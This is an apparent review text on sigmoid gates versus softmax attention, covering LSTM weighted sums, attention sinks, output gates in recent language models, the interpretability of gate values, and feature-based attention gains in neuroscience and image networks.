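With only two positions, the softmax weight of the first is exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)), which equals σ(s₁ − s₂). A sigmoid gate σ(s) is therefore the softmax weight of a score s when the only other score is fixed at 0. In a highway layer, the option with score 0 also has a value, the old feature x. For each channel, the layer averages the new feature and x with weights T and 1 − T, which sum to 1, just as softmax attention averages over positions.

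Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, found a closer connection in the LSTM. If we keep replacing c_{t−1} in the update rule by its own formula, the memory becomes a sum over all earlier steps:

c_t = Σⱼ w_j ⊙ c̃_j, with w_j = i_j ⊙ f_{j+1} ⊙ … ⊙ f_t.

The weight of an earlier step is its input gate times every forget gate after it. For example, suppose a channel has input gates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 at three steps, and forget gates of 0.5 and 0.9 at the second and third. The weights after the third step are 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.41 for the first, 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the second and 0.8 for the third.

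This resembles attention over the past, with three differences that Levy and colleagues list. An LSTM has a separate weight for each channel, while an attention head has one weight for the whole value vector. An LSTM's weight on each word can only shrink as the sequence goes on, which favours recent words. The weights also do not have to sum to 1. They sum to about 1.66 in the example, and the sum can be as large as the number of steps. Some recurrent networks tie the input and forget gates together so that i = 1 − f, which makes their memory a weighted average. With the example's forget gates and an input gate of 1 at the first step, the weights are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10.

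Levy and colleagues tested whether this weighted sum accounts for most of the LSTM's performance by removing parts of the LSTM and retraining it. The table shows results for two of their four tasks. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word (lower is better), and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference (higher is better).

| Version | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
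| full LSTM | 83.9 | 38.19 |
| content from the current word only | 80.5 | 37.84 |
| the same, without the output gate | 81.6 | 38.36 |
| content and gates from the current word only | 83.3 | 36.98 |
| no gates and no memory vector | 140.9 | 26.52 |

In the second version, each c̃_j depends on a single word, so all the context in the memory comes from the weights. This version performs about as well as the full LSTM. The last row is only limited evidence for gating, because the version in that row lacks both the gates and the additive memory. Levy and colleagues call the additive connection the most important element. The experiments support the importance of a gated sum, but they do not isolate the effect of the gates.

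Baldi and Vershynin (2023), in *The Quarks of Attention*, go further and try to reduce all attention mechanisms to a few basic operations. A standard neural network has three kinds of quantity: connection weights, the weighted sum inside each unit, and each unit's output. Any of the three could send an attention signal, any could receive it, and the signal could be added or multiplied, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possibilities. They assume that the signal always comes from a unit's output, since this holds in existing designs, and are left with six. Some of the six turn out to be redundant. For instance, adding one output to another does nothing that an extra ordinary unit could not do. Three remain:

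- adding a signal to a unit's weighted sum, where a large negative signal can switch the unit off;
- output gating, which multiplies a unit's output and so affects every unit that receives it;
- synaptic gating, which multiplies one connection and so affects only the unit at its end.

Channel gates are a case of output gating because every filter in the next layer receives the scaled feature map. Softmax attention uses both output gating and synaptic gating. For n positions and vectors of m entries, one head uses m × n² output gatings to compute its dot products and n² synaptic gatings to apply its weights. With 1,000 positions and 64 entries, that is 64 million output gatings and 1 million synaptic gatings.

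A softmax weight of 0.01 means that one position receives almost nothing from another through one head, though the second position may still contribute heavily to other positions or through other heads. A channel gate of 0.01, however, nearly removes the gated signal for everything that uses the block's output.

Baldi and Vershynin use "gating" for any multiplication of one signal by another, including by factors above 1 or below 0. By this definition, a transformer consists largely of gating. But query-key products are not gates in the narrower sense of multipliers between 0 and 1. Their classification also does not distinguish weights that compete from those that do not.

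### A softmax with a sink is a gated softmax

OpenAI's GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model, uses a modified softmax in which the attention weights on the tokens can sum to less than 1. Each head has an additional learned score b, the sink score, which is included in the softmax but has no value vector, so any weight the sink receives adds nothing to the output.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, and Gollapudi and colleagues both prove that this is exactly the same as multiplying ordinary softmax attention by a sigmoid gate. Write Z for the sum of exp(s_m) over all real positions, and α_j = exp(s_j) / Z for the ordinary weight. The weight with a sink is

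α̃_j = exp(s_j) / (Z + eᵇ)

= α_j × Z / (Z + eᵇ)

= α_j × σ(ln Z − b).

Finally, dividing the numerator and denominator by Z gives 1 / (1 + e^(b − ln Z)), which is the sigmoid of ln Z − b.

For the scores (2, −2, 0, −3), Z is about 8.57 and ln Z about 2.15. With a sink score of 0, the gate is σ(2.15) ≈ 0.90.

| Score | Ordinary softmax | Softmax with sink | Ordinary × 0.896 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.862 | 0.772 | 0.772 |
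| −2 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 0 | 0.117 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| −3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The four weights now sum to 0.896, and the sink takes the remaining 0.104. Adding 2 to the four scores raises this sum, the gate, to 0.98, and subtracting 5 lowers it to 0.05. Softmax attention with a sink can therefore represent "nothing here". *Heads of Security* (2026) notes, in discussing GPT-OSS, that the shift cancels again if the sink score moves by the same amount.

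The gate depends only on the total Z, so Gollapudi and colleagues are not quite right to interpret it as open when the scores are concentrated and nearly closed when they are diffuse. Four equal scores of 0.76 spread the attention evenly, but they give the same total as (2, −2, 0, −3) and therefore the same gate of 0.90. Z also grows with the number of positions. With a sink score of 0, four positions that each score 0 give a gate of 0.80, and a thousand give 0.999.

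The identity also helps explain one of their results. With 10,000 documents to search, adding a sink raised the share of questions for which their model found the right document from 0.2% to only 2.5%. The gate scales all of a head's weights by the same factor, so it cannot raise the right document's weight relative to those of the wrong ones.

Fu and colleagues extend the argument to ordinary transformers, where the first token often acts as the sink. If its value vector is close to zero, the weight on it adds almost nothing to the output, and 1 minus that weight acts as a gate on the other tokens. To test this, they set the first token's value vector to exactly zero in two Qwen3 language models and measured the average score on nine benchmarks. Doing this only in heads that give the first token more than 75% of their weight on average barely changed the smaller model's score (70.36 to 70.38).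 Doing it in every head lowered that score to 64.10, and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 75.42 to 50.27. Fu and colleagues call the loss from zeroing every head negligible, which might be fair for the larger model, whose score dropped by one point, but not for the smaller one. The hidden gate seems to describe heads with a strong sink well, but not attention heads in general. Some newer language models instead put an explicit sigmoid gate after attention, as the next section explains.

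### Hard cases

The usual pairings are softmax with positions and sigmoid with channels, but a network can also combine them the other way round.

**A softmax over channels.** *A Systematic Approach to Featurization for Cancer Drug Sensitivity Predictions* (2020) allows a sigmoid, a tanh or a softmax to produce the channel multipliers, and observes that only the softmax restricts how much information passes through the layer. In the three-channel network from the first section, the scores that produce gates of (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) would give softmax weights of about (0.88, 0.10, 0.02), reducing the output from 3.45 to 0.88. The result is still a rescaled copy of the features, but the weights are relative because they sum to 1. With 256 channels the average weight is 1/256, so a softmax weight of 0.02 would be about five times the average, whereas a sigmoid gate of 0.02 means the channel is almost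 off.

*Attention in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, describes "multidimensional" attention, which uses a separate softmax to compute each channel's weights over positions. The result is an average, as in ordinary attention, but different channels can draw on different words, as they can in an LSTM.

Attention over positions can also use a sigmoid. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) tries sigmoid weights for tasks such as answering questions about images, where it makes sense for objects not to compete. *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats softmax and sigmoid attention as separate types. If the network adds up the sigmoid-weighted value vectors, the result is a sum, not an average. With the scores (2, −2, 0, −3) and the same vector v at all four positions, the output is 1.55 × v. The position gates of Guha Roy and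 colleagues also use a sigmoid but leave each scaled response in its place, so the result is a rescaled copy of the feature map.

An experiment in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) measured the percentage of heads in which the first token acts as a sink. It was 18.18% in a language model with ordinary softmax attention, 0.44% with sigmoid weights, and 30.24% with sigmoid weights divided by their sum, so that raising one lowers the others. The models' prediction errors were nearly the same (3.73, 3.70 and 3.74, respectively). The sinks therefore appear to come from the requirement that the weights sum to 1, not from the exponential function, although the exact size of the gap is uncertain because the figure for plain sigmoid weights relies on substitute scores.

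*Heads of Security* adds the logarithm of a sigmoid gate to each position's score before the softmax. Since exp(s + ln g) = g × exp(s), this multiplies the position's exponential by its gate g, and the softmax then divides by the new total. If every gate is 0.1, the weights are the same as if every gate were 1. So although the gates come from a sigmoid, only their relative sizes affect the weights. This no longer holds if the model has a sink whose score is ungated. In the example with a sink score of 0, a gate of 0.1 on every real position lowers their total weight from 0.90 to 0.46. *Heads of Security* gates the sink too, so that equal gates have no effect.

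*Attention as Activation* (2020) notes that ordinary activation functions fit the same formula. ReLU multiplies its input by 1 if the input is positive and by 0 otherwise, so it is a hard, input-dependent gate. Swish multiplies its input by a sigmoid, so it is a soft one. According to the paper, these gates differ from channel attention only in that they depend on a single number, while an attention module uses a wider context. The parameter-free version of the SE block, g = σ(z), lies in between because it uses the average of one whole map. Few people would read the zeros and ones of a ReLU as a record of what a network attends to, so multiplying a feature by a number between 0 and 1 is not enough to justify reading a channel gate that way.

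## Gates on the attention output of language models

The sink term in GPT-OSS lets a softmax head output almost nothing. A sigmoid gate placed after the attention does the same and is more flexible, because the model computes it from the token's whole vector and can give each channel its own value. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30 variants of gated attention, and the developers of several large models have since adopted the design.

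### Where the gate sits

For each token, an attention layer joins the outputs of its heads into one long vector Y, multiplies it by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the token's vector. Qiu and colleagues put a gate just before W_O:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW),

where X is the token's normalised vector as it enters the layer and W is a learned matrix. In their larger model each layer has 32 heads with 128 channels each, so every token gets 4,096 gate values per layer. A cheaper version computes one value per head, or 32 per token. The softmax itself stays as it was. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the cheaper version, points out that the gate only controls how strongly each head contributes to the token's vector.

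Qiu and colleagues trained dense models with 1.7 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion on up to 3.5 trillion tokens of text. The mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, so they use about 2.5 billion parameters per token. The perplexities below come from the larger model after training on 400 billion tokens.

Without a gate, the perplexity was 6.026. A gate on the queries, on the keys or after W_O hardly helped (5.981 to 6.017). A gate on the value vectors lowered it to 5.820, and a gate on the attention output to 5.761. Adding 16 query heads instead, which adds as many weights as the full gate, lowered the perplexity only to 5.953. One gate per head reached 5.792 with less than a hundredth of the full gate's weights.

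Qiu and colleagues attribute part of this to the gate's position. The matrix that produces the values and the output matrix W_O are two linear steps in a row, which together can do no more than one linear step. A gate between them adds a nonlinearity that removes this limit, whereas a gate after W_O leaves it in place. Normalising each head's output, which is also nonlinear, lowered the perplexity to 5.847 without a gate, about two thirds of the full gate's improvement. Much of the gate's benefit may therefore have little to do with selecting which information to pass on.

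The gate also made training more stable. Doubling the learning rate of a 48-layer dense model raised the perplexity of the ungated version from 7.42 to 9.20, but that of the gated version only from 7.29 to 7.33.

### Which models use it

The gate was in production models within a year or so. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, name Qwen3-Next as an example, a model from the same company as Qiu and colleagues' research team. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), its successor Qwen3.5 has the gate in its softmax attention layers, which make up a quarter of all layers. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, report a similar arrangement in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, where 24 of the 93 layers use gated softmax attention and the others use a recurrent mechanism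 that needs less computation.

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* describe one gate per channel, while *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes one per head and rewrites it as a sink term that depends on the input.

### What the gates do to the attention sink

Qiu and colleagues also measured the average gate value and the share of attention that goes to the first token, averaged over all layers.

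| Version | Mean gate | Attention to first token (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| no gate | – | 46.7 | 6.026 |
| one gate per head and channel | 0.116 | 4.8 | 5.761 |
| one gate per head | 0.172 | 7.3 | 5.792 |
| same channel gates for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1 | 5.801 |
| gates on the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7 | 5.820 |
| static gates | 0.335 | 36.4 | 5.917 |
| gates confined to [0.5, 1] | 0.653 | 45.1 | 5.900 |

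The sink nearly disappears only in the second and third rows. In both, the gate depends on the current token, differs between heads and can get close to zero. When one of these properties is missing, most of the sink remains. A gate that cannot fall below 0.5 barely reduces the sink, because it can at most halve a head's output. Gates on the value vectors depend on the earlier tokens instead of the current one, so they cannot close a head for one token and open it for the next.

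Static gates add nothing to what the network can compute, because multiplying each channel by a fixed number is linear and the model could achieve the same by rescaling the rows of W_O. Their effect on perplexity and on the sink must therefore come from a change in how training proceeds, or from chance differences between training runs. This conflicts with the explanation from Qiu and colleagues, who attribute the improvement in the static-gate row to added non-linearity.

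Qiu and colleagues found that their gated model learned to produce larger attention outputs and then shrink them. The average size of the attention output was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it. The output after the gate was about as large as in the model with no gate, so a mean gate of 0.116 does not necessarily mean that the gated model makes little use of attention.

### How a head outputs nothing without a gate

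An ungated head can reduce its output to almost zero by attending to a sink whose value vector is close to zero. Suppose the first token's value vector is (0, 0) and the other tokens' values average (4, 2). A head that gives the first token a weight of 0.9 outputs 0.1 × (4, 2) = (0.4, 0.2). A gated head can give the first token a weight of only 0.05, which produces a weighted average of (3.8, 1.9), and then multiply that by a gate of 0.105. The output is again about (0.4, 0.2), although the two attention maps are very different.

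*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how models such as Llama and Qwen turn the first token into an attention sink.

1. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself. Its attention output is then a fixed linear function of its own vector, whatever text follows.
2. One or two early layers add enormous values, often in the thousands, to a few channels of this vector. In the seven models they tested, this happened for more than 98% of all vocabulary items when they stood in first position.
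3. Each later layer normalises the vector before it computes keys and values. The few huge channels dominate the result, so the normalised vector is nearly the same whichever token comes first.
4. The first token's key is therefore nearly constant too, and a head can learn queries that match it by default.

Huge activations help attention sinks form but are not required. When Sun and colleagues added an extra normalisation step to each layer's output, the largest activation in their own 7-billion-parameter model fell from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%.

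### Four explanations of why gates remove sinks

Several papers from 2026 try to explain what the sink did and why the gate replaces it. They agree that a head needs a way to contribute little, but disagree about whether the sink does anything else and how much of the gate's benefit comes from meeting this need.

**The sink as a learned gate.** Sun and colleagues trained their model with several kinds of gate on the attention output. They measured the share of heads with a sink, whereas Qiu and colleagues measured the share of attention that goes to the sink.

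| What the gate depends on | Number of gates per token | Heads with a sink (%) |
|---|---|---|
| no gate | – | 46.0 |
| the token's current vector | one per channel | 4.5 |
| the token's current vector | one per head | 6.4 |
| the token's current vector | one for all heads | 31.2 |
| nothing (static) | one per channel | 42.2 |
| the token's position | – | 41.1 |
| the token's identity only | – | 31.1 |

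Sun and colleagues conclude that a sink is an improvised gate, which disappears once the model has a real gate that depends on context. Their results agree well with those of Qiu and colleagues on a different architecture. However, perplexity was 10.0 or 10.1 in nearly all versions, so removing sinks did not improve prediction here. Sun and colleagues also argue, more specifically, that a sink lets a head put most of its weight on nearby words and little on distant ones. When they computed the training loss only on predictions with long preceding texts, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 13.0% without any gate.

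*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) argues that gates can give softmax attention heads two abilities they lack: outputting nothing (abstention) and removing irrelevant information from a value vector while keeping the useful part (filtering). Wang trained small models that use a sink score like the one in GPT-OSS for abstention and a gate on each value vector, computed only from that vector, for filtering.

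In a model with 10 million parameters, the sink score lowered the prediction loss by 0.0185, and the filter lowered it by a further 0.0036. With 124 million parameters, the two reductions were about equal (0.0052 and 0.0054). Wang suggests that earlier studies credited gates with different benefits partly because their models differed in size. The effect of model size is less certain at 350 million parameters, where the benefit of the sink score ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0271 across three training runs.

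The value gate alone left the sink in place, with 7.1% of attention on the first token, against 6.0% without the gate. This matches the row for value gates in Qiu and colleagues' table. The sink score reduced the share to 0.5%. Wang classifies Qiu and colleagues' output gate as a way for a head to abstain that cannot filter individual values, because it acts after the head has averaged them. That is correct for a single gate per head, but with one gate per channel, the model can also remove noise from the average if the noise and the useful information are in different channels.

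Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that attention sinks that look identical on an attention map can do different things. In an adaptive no-operation, the sink's value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing. In a broadcast, the value vector has a normal size, and the head adds the same information to many positions.

They tested the distinction between no-operation and broadcast sinks on transformers trained on images. Zeroing the value vector of a no-operation sink hardly changed the network's final representations, whereas doing so for a broadcast sink changed them substantially. When they trained an image transformer with Qiu and colleagues' gate, no-operation sinks fell from 0.25 to 0.00 per image, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a separate pathway for shared information reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53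 per image.

A gate may remove one kind of sink and encourage another. It is unclear how far this applies to language models, where tokens cannot attend to later ones. Qiu and colleagues' figure of 4.8% covers only the first token, so it would not reflect sinks elsewhere in the text. Sinks are also harder to classify in gated models, because the gate can cancel a value vector of normal size, so the vector's size no longer shows whether the sink contributes anything.

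**Contraction of sink directions.** For Kim and colleagues, the question is why the gate should weaken the sink in particular when it shrinks nearly everything. They look at the outputs for all tokens in a passage together. If many tokens attend to the same sink, their outputs share a component, which shows up as a strong pattern across the passage. Kim and colleagues describe this component by its direction u in the space of channels, and by numbers s_i for how strongly it appears at each token i, with squares that sum to 1. Gating multiplies the component's energy (its squared size) by

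α = Σᵢ s_i² × ‖g_i ⊙ u‖²,

where g_i is the gate vector at token i and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Since gates are at most 1, α is too, and the gate can only contract the component.

For example, suppose two tokens have s² = 0.5 each, a component lies entirely in the first of two channels, and the gate vectors are (0.1, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.9). Then α = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.05. Replacing each gate vector with its average gives gates of 0.5 and 0.6 and raises α to about 0.31. Unlike a single average value, a gate with one value per channel can close the channels that carry the sink component and leave others open.

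Kim and colleagues then measured how much of each pattern remains in a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters, using 16 passages of 512 tokens.

| Share that remains after the gate | Patterns strongly aligned with sinks | Weakly aligned patterns |
|---|---|---|
| raw energy | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| after standardising each channel | 0.740 | 0.945 |
| the same, with averaged gates | 0.957 | 0.990 |

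After standardisation, which cancels any shrinking that affects a channel equally at all tokens, the element-wise gate removes 26% of the sink-aligned patterns and 5.5% of the others, while averaged gates remove only 4.3% and 1.0%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the gate weakens sink-aligned structure beyond a uniform reduction in size. However, averaged gates still remove about four times as large a proportion of the sink-aligned patterns as of the others, so averaging mostly changes the amount removed, not the ratio. In raw energy, the gate reduces both equally, by about 95%. Kim and colleagues' criterion for sinks selects the most attended tokens in each layer even where no token receives a large share of attention, so some of these "sinks" may be weak.

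This selectivity between channels does not seem necessary for removing the attention sink. A single gate per head scales all of that head's channels equally, yet it reduced first-token attention to 7.3% in an experiment by Qiu and colleagues and the share of sink heads to 6.4% in one by Sun and colleagues. These results favour the simpler explanation that a head needs a way to produce a small output. The contraction of particular directions may be an additional effect of gating each channel separately.

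None of the explanations shows that models improve because sinks are removed. In Qiu and colleagues' table, gates on the value vectors achieve over three quarters of the output gates' improvement in perplexity, while 29.7% of attention still goes to the first token. The gated model's clearest advantage was on texts much longer than those in training. On RULER, which tests finding and using information in long inputs, it scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens, against 31.7 for the model without gates. At 32,000 tokens, a length both models had trained on, the scores were nearly equal (79.8 and 79.5).

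The effect may also depend on scale and on the training task. Rizwan and colleagues did not find it in models of about a million parameters, and changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink from an ungated model. Results from models that small are weak evidence about large ones, but Sun and colleagues also found that the choice of training examples can make sinks disappear.

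### What an attention map leaves out

People often inspect a language model by plotting its attention weights as a map of which tokens each token attends to. In a gated head, this map can mislead because it omits the gate, which controls how much of the head's output passes through. For example, a head might put 90% of its weight on one name in the text while a gate of 0.01 removes nearly all of what the head retrieved.

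Attention maps of ungated heads are also incomplete, because they leave out the size of the value vectors. But in those maps, a heavy weight on the first token at least hints that the head is inactive. In a gated model, the map can look more meaningful because the weight is spread over actual words, and the reader has to check the gate values to see whether the head is inactive.

With one gate per head, we can correct the attention map by multiplying each token's row of weights by that token's gate. This lowers the whole row without changing how it ranks the earlier tokens. If the head has one gate per channel, the ranking can also be wrong. Suppose a head gives two earlier tokens a weight of 0.5 each, and their value vectors are (4, 0) and (0, 4). With a gate vector of (0.9, 0.05), they contribute (1.8, 0) and (0, 0.1) to the gated output. The first contribution is 18 times as large as the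 second, although the map shows equal attention. To compare tokens in such a head, we need to multiply each weighted value vector by the gate and then by W_O.

Some interpretability research already takes the gate into account. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) replaces parts of a model's internal signals to find out what they do. Its experiments on Qwen3.6-27B replace the head outputs after the gate has multiplied them, not the raw weighted averages.

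### Reading residual gates as importance

If the gate matters so much, perhaps we should read the gate instead of the map. Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *What Layers When*, try this with GateSkip, a method that lets a language model skip layers for some tokens. GateSkip puts a gate vector on everything that an attention or feed-forward module (the part of a layer that works on one token at a time) adds to a token's vector:

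h_new = h + o ⊙ σ(Wh + b),

where h is the token's vector and o is the module's output. They start from a trained model with all gates near 1, and then fine-tune the model and the gates together with a penalty that pushes the gates down. To decide which tokens skip a module, GateSkip averages each token's gate vector into one number and skips the tokens with the lowest averages.

The ranking is useful for saving computation. A gated Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 23.5% on two reasoning benchmarks without skipping tokens and 22.1% when skipping saved 15% of the computation. Skipping tokens at random in a model without gates reduced accuracy to 1.7%. The ungated model scored 31.0% with no skipping, so adding the gates itself lowered accuracy considerably.

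Laitenberger and colleagues treat the gate values as a sign of what the model is processing. They show heatmaps for two prompts. In one, a request for instructions to build a chemical weapon, the words "chemical weapon" and "please" have high gates. They suggest that the model may be "thinking" about whether to comply, and that such values could help detect dangerous requests even after someone has disabled the model's safeguards. They also compared kinds of words, examined the distribution of gate values, and averaged the gates for each vocabulary item over three benchmarks. The marker that begins every text had the highest average.

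In one attention layer, the average gate values of tokens that GateSkip skips cluster around 0.685 and 0.692, and those of tokens it keeps cluster around 0.702. Laitenberger and colleagues note that moving a gate from 0.69 to 0.70 changes the update by only about 1.5%. A heatmap scaled to such a narrow range can make these small differences look large. Averages also hide differences between channels, since a value of 0.69 could mean that every gate is at 0.69 or that 69% of them are fully open and the rest closed. The averages therefore cannot establish the researchers' conclusion that no gates collapse to zero.

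They doubt that models use the start marker merely to absorb excess attention, because its gate is high and they argue that a redundant token would have low gates. But a gate at that position scales what a module writes into the marker's own vector, not what other tokens read from it. In Sun and colleagues' account, a model has to write very large values into the first token's vector to turn it into a sink, so we would expect high gates there if the token's purpose is to absorb attention.

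The language model also changes when it is trained with the gates. When the researchers froze the model and trained only the gates, accuracy at 15% savings was 12.7%, compared with 23.2% when they trained both. They infer that the model learns to store cues about relevance in its vectors for the gates to use, so a heatmap from GateSkip may provide little information about the original Llama model.

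The evidence from the chemical-weapon prompt is a single heatmap. Laitenberger and colleagues did not compare harmful requests with harmless ones, or check whether the model's refusal depended on the highlighted words. Their skipping results show that the ranking of tokens helps to decide where this fine-tuned model can save computation, but they do not show which words determined its answer.

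## Gains set from outside: feature attention in the brain and in networks

No one specified what the gates in the networks described so far should select, so we can only infer what a gate value means. In some experiments, however, researchers choose the gains themselves, so they know what each value is supposed to mean and can check whether it has the intended effect. The idea comes from the finding in neuroscience that attending to a feature changes how strongly neurons respond.

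### The feature similarity gain model

Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to a preferred feature, such as upward motion. In the feature similarity gain model, which Stefan Treue and Julio Martinez-Trujillo proposed in 1999, attending to a feature multiplies each neuron's activity by a factor that depends on how similar that feature is to the neuron's preferred one. The factor is above 1 for neurons that prefer the attended feature and below 1 for neurons that prefer the opposite. Like a channel gate, it applies across the whole field of view.

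In *Feature-Based Attention Increases the Selectivity of Population Responses in Primate Visual Cortex*, Martinez-Trujillo and Treue (2004) tested the model on 135 neurons in a motion-processing area of two monkeys. A monkey attended to one pattern of moving dots and ignored a second one that moved inside the neuron's receptive field (the part of the view to which the neuron responds). When the monkey switched attention from the neuron's least preferred direction to the neuron's preferred direction, the response to the ignored pattern rose by 12% if that pattern moved in the preferred direction and by 13% if it moved the opposite way. The factor therefore depends on the direction the monkey attends to and hardly at all on the direction of the pattern in the receptive field.

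They also compared these responses with a neutral condition, in which the monkey watched a small coloured square. Attention to the preferred direction raised responses by 7%, attention to a direction about 90 degrees away made no difference, and attention to the opposite direction lowered them by 12%. These changes correspond to gains of 1.07, 1 and 0.88.

### The model in an image network

Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, applied the same rule to VGG-16, an image network with 13 convolutional layers that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. They first measured how much each feature map prefers each of 20 categories, such as toasters or artichokes. A map's tuning value for a category is

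f = (average activity for the category − average activity for all images) / standard deviation over all images.

To make the network attend to toasters, Lindsay and Miller multiply each map u_c by a gain that depends on its tuning value for toasters:

y_c = (1 + βf_c) × u_c.

β controls the strength of attention. At β = 0.75, a map with a tuning value of 0.8 gets a gain of 1.6, a map with a value of −0.8 gets 0.4, and a map with no preference stays unchanged. These gains are not gates, because they can exceed 1. Lindsay and Miller tried values of β up to 11.85. At that strength, any map with a tuning value below about −0.08 gets a negative gain.

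Twenty yes-or-no classifiers, one per category, replaced the network's last layer and were trained on ordinary photographs. The test images were harder, made of either two photographs overlaid transparently or four arranged in a grid. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and without gains the classifiers were right 64.4% of the time on the overlaid images and 55.6% on the grids. Tuning-based gains at the last convolutional layer raised these figures by 18.8 and 22.8 percentage points.

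These are best-case results, because Lindsay and Miller used the strength that worked best for each category and layer. A reviewer objected that trying many strengths could produce an improvement by itself, so Lindsay and Miller added a control in which every map had the same tuning value. This uniform scaling did not improve performance, and reversing the sign of the tuning values made it worse. The benefit therefore depends on which maps the gains amplify.

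With moderate gains in the last layer, the network detected many more of the target objects and raised few false alarms. Stronger gains produced more false alarms until accuracy fell, because amplifying an object's features makes every image look a little more like that object.

*Feature-based Attention in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2015), an earlier study on a smaller network, compared four versions of the rule. Multiplying worked better than adding, and worked best when it amplified some maps and suppressed others. The study did not test a version that only suppresses features, as a gate does.

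### What a feature map prefers and what its activity does

Tuning values describe which images activate a map, but not how the rest of the network uses its activity. To measure this second property, Lindsay and Miller computed the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to each map's activity, averaged it over positions and images, and reversed its sign. A positive gradient value means that more activity in the map would reduce the error.

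The two properties can differ even in a very simple network. Suppose two feature maps, A and B, have these average activities:

| Image | A | B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| toaster | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| football helmet | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| artichoke | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dough | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Perhaps both maps respond to shiny surfaces. A classifier that computes B − A can pick out toasters, because only they get a positive score. By the tuning formula, map A prefers toasters, since its activity for them (5) is above its average (3.25). But the classifier gives A a negative weight to rule out helmets. If we raise A by 20% to help the network find toasters, the toaster's score drops from 1 to 0.

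Lindsay and Miller found such mismatches throughout VGG-16. The correlation between tuning and gradient values was about 0.2 in the early layers and rose to about 0.5 in the late ones. Even in the last four convolutional layers, some maps strongly tuned to a category had negative gradient values for it.

They then repeated the detection experiment with gradient values in place of tuning values. Both kinds of gain worked about equally well in the last layers. Gradient-based gains worked significantly better in the middle of the network, at layers 5 to 8 for overlaid images and 5 to 9 for grids. Tuning-based gains helped least in the early layers.

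How sharply the maps are tuned does not fully explain why the effect of the gains varies by layer. In a second task, the network had to detect striped patterns of a given orientation. The maps in the middle layers were most sharply tuned to orientation, but tuning-based gains again worked better in later layers. The largest improvement was 14.4 points, at layer 10.

To see why, Lindsay and Miller applied gains at one layer and recorded activity in the layers after it. When they amplified the maps that preferred an orientation, the maps that preferred it in later layers did not necessarily become more active, and the pattern faded from layer to layer. When they instead applied gradient-based gains, the gains did not follow tuning at that layer, but by the last layer the maps that preferred the attended orientation had become more active. A neuroscientist who recorded only from the last layer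 might conclude that attention acts there according to tuning, although the gains came from an earlier layer and followed a different rule.

It is not clear which rule the brain follows. Lindsay and Miller cite recordings in which a neuron's tuning and the effect of attention on it had a correlation of 0.52, so other factors may also matter. They propose a test with two tasks that share a cue. In one, the subject reports whether a given orientation is present, and in the other, the subject reports the colour of the pattern with that orientation. Tuning-based attention would change a neuron's activity in the same way in both tasks. In their network, the gradient values for the two tasks were uncorrelated or slightly negatively correlated, so the best gain for a feature depended on the task as well as the feature.

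### Separating gain from its side effects

When an animal attends to a place, neurons respond more strongly to what is there, and their receptive fields shrink and shift towards it. Either change might explain why attention improves vision, and in the brain they occur together. In *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance*, Fox, Birman and Gardner (2023) separated the two changes in CORnet-Z, a four-layer network modelled on the primate visual system.

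Fox and colleagues had a network detect an object in a grid of four photographs, with a cue indicating which photograph might contain it. They multiplied the input by a map of gains that peaked at the cued photograph. A peak gain of 4 helped the network about as much as the cue helped human observers. The gains also moved and resized the receptive fields of later units, as attention does in the brain. The researchers then built versions of the network, each with only one of these changes. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a grid with the object higher than one without it.

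| Version | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| no gain | 0.71 |
| gain with a peak of 4 | 0.80 |
| shifted receptive fields, no gain | 0.71 |
| resized receptive fields, no gain | 0.69 |
| altered sensitivity within receptive fields, no gain | 0.69 |
| uniform gain over the cued photograph | 0.78 |

Only the versions with gain improved on the original network. The versions without gain are an imperfect test, because rewiring a trained network can harm it and might hide a small benefit. In another experiment that avoids this problem, Fox and colleagues measured how much of the gain reached each position in the last layer. Multiplying the last layer of the unmodified network by these values raised its AUC to 0.79, and dividing them out of the network with gain brought its AUC back down to 0.72. The gain therefore accounts for nearly all of the benefit in this network.

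It is less certain how far the result applies to the brain, where attention changes responses by much less than a factor of 4. Fox and colleagues suggest that the brain amplifies small gains as signals pass from one area to the next. In a trial with an added nonlinear step, a gain of 1.1 grew to 1.37 after one layer.

### Known instructions, learned values

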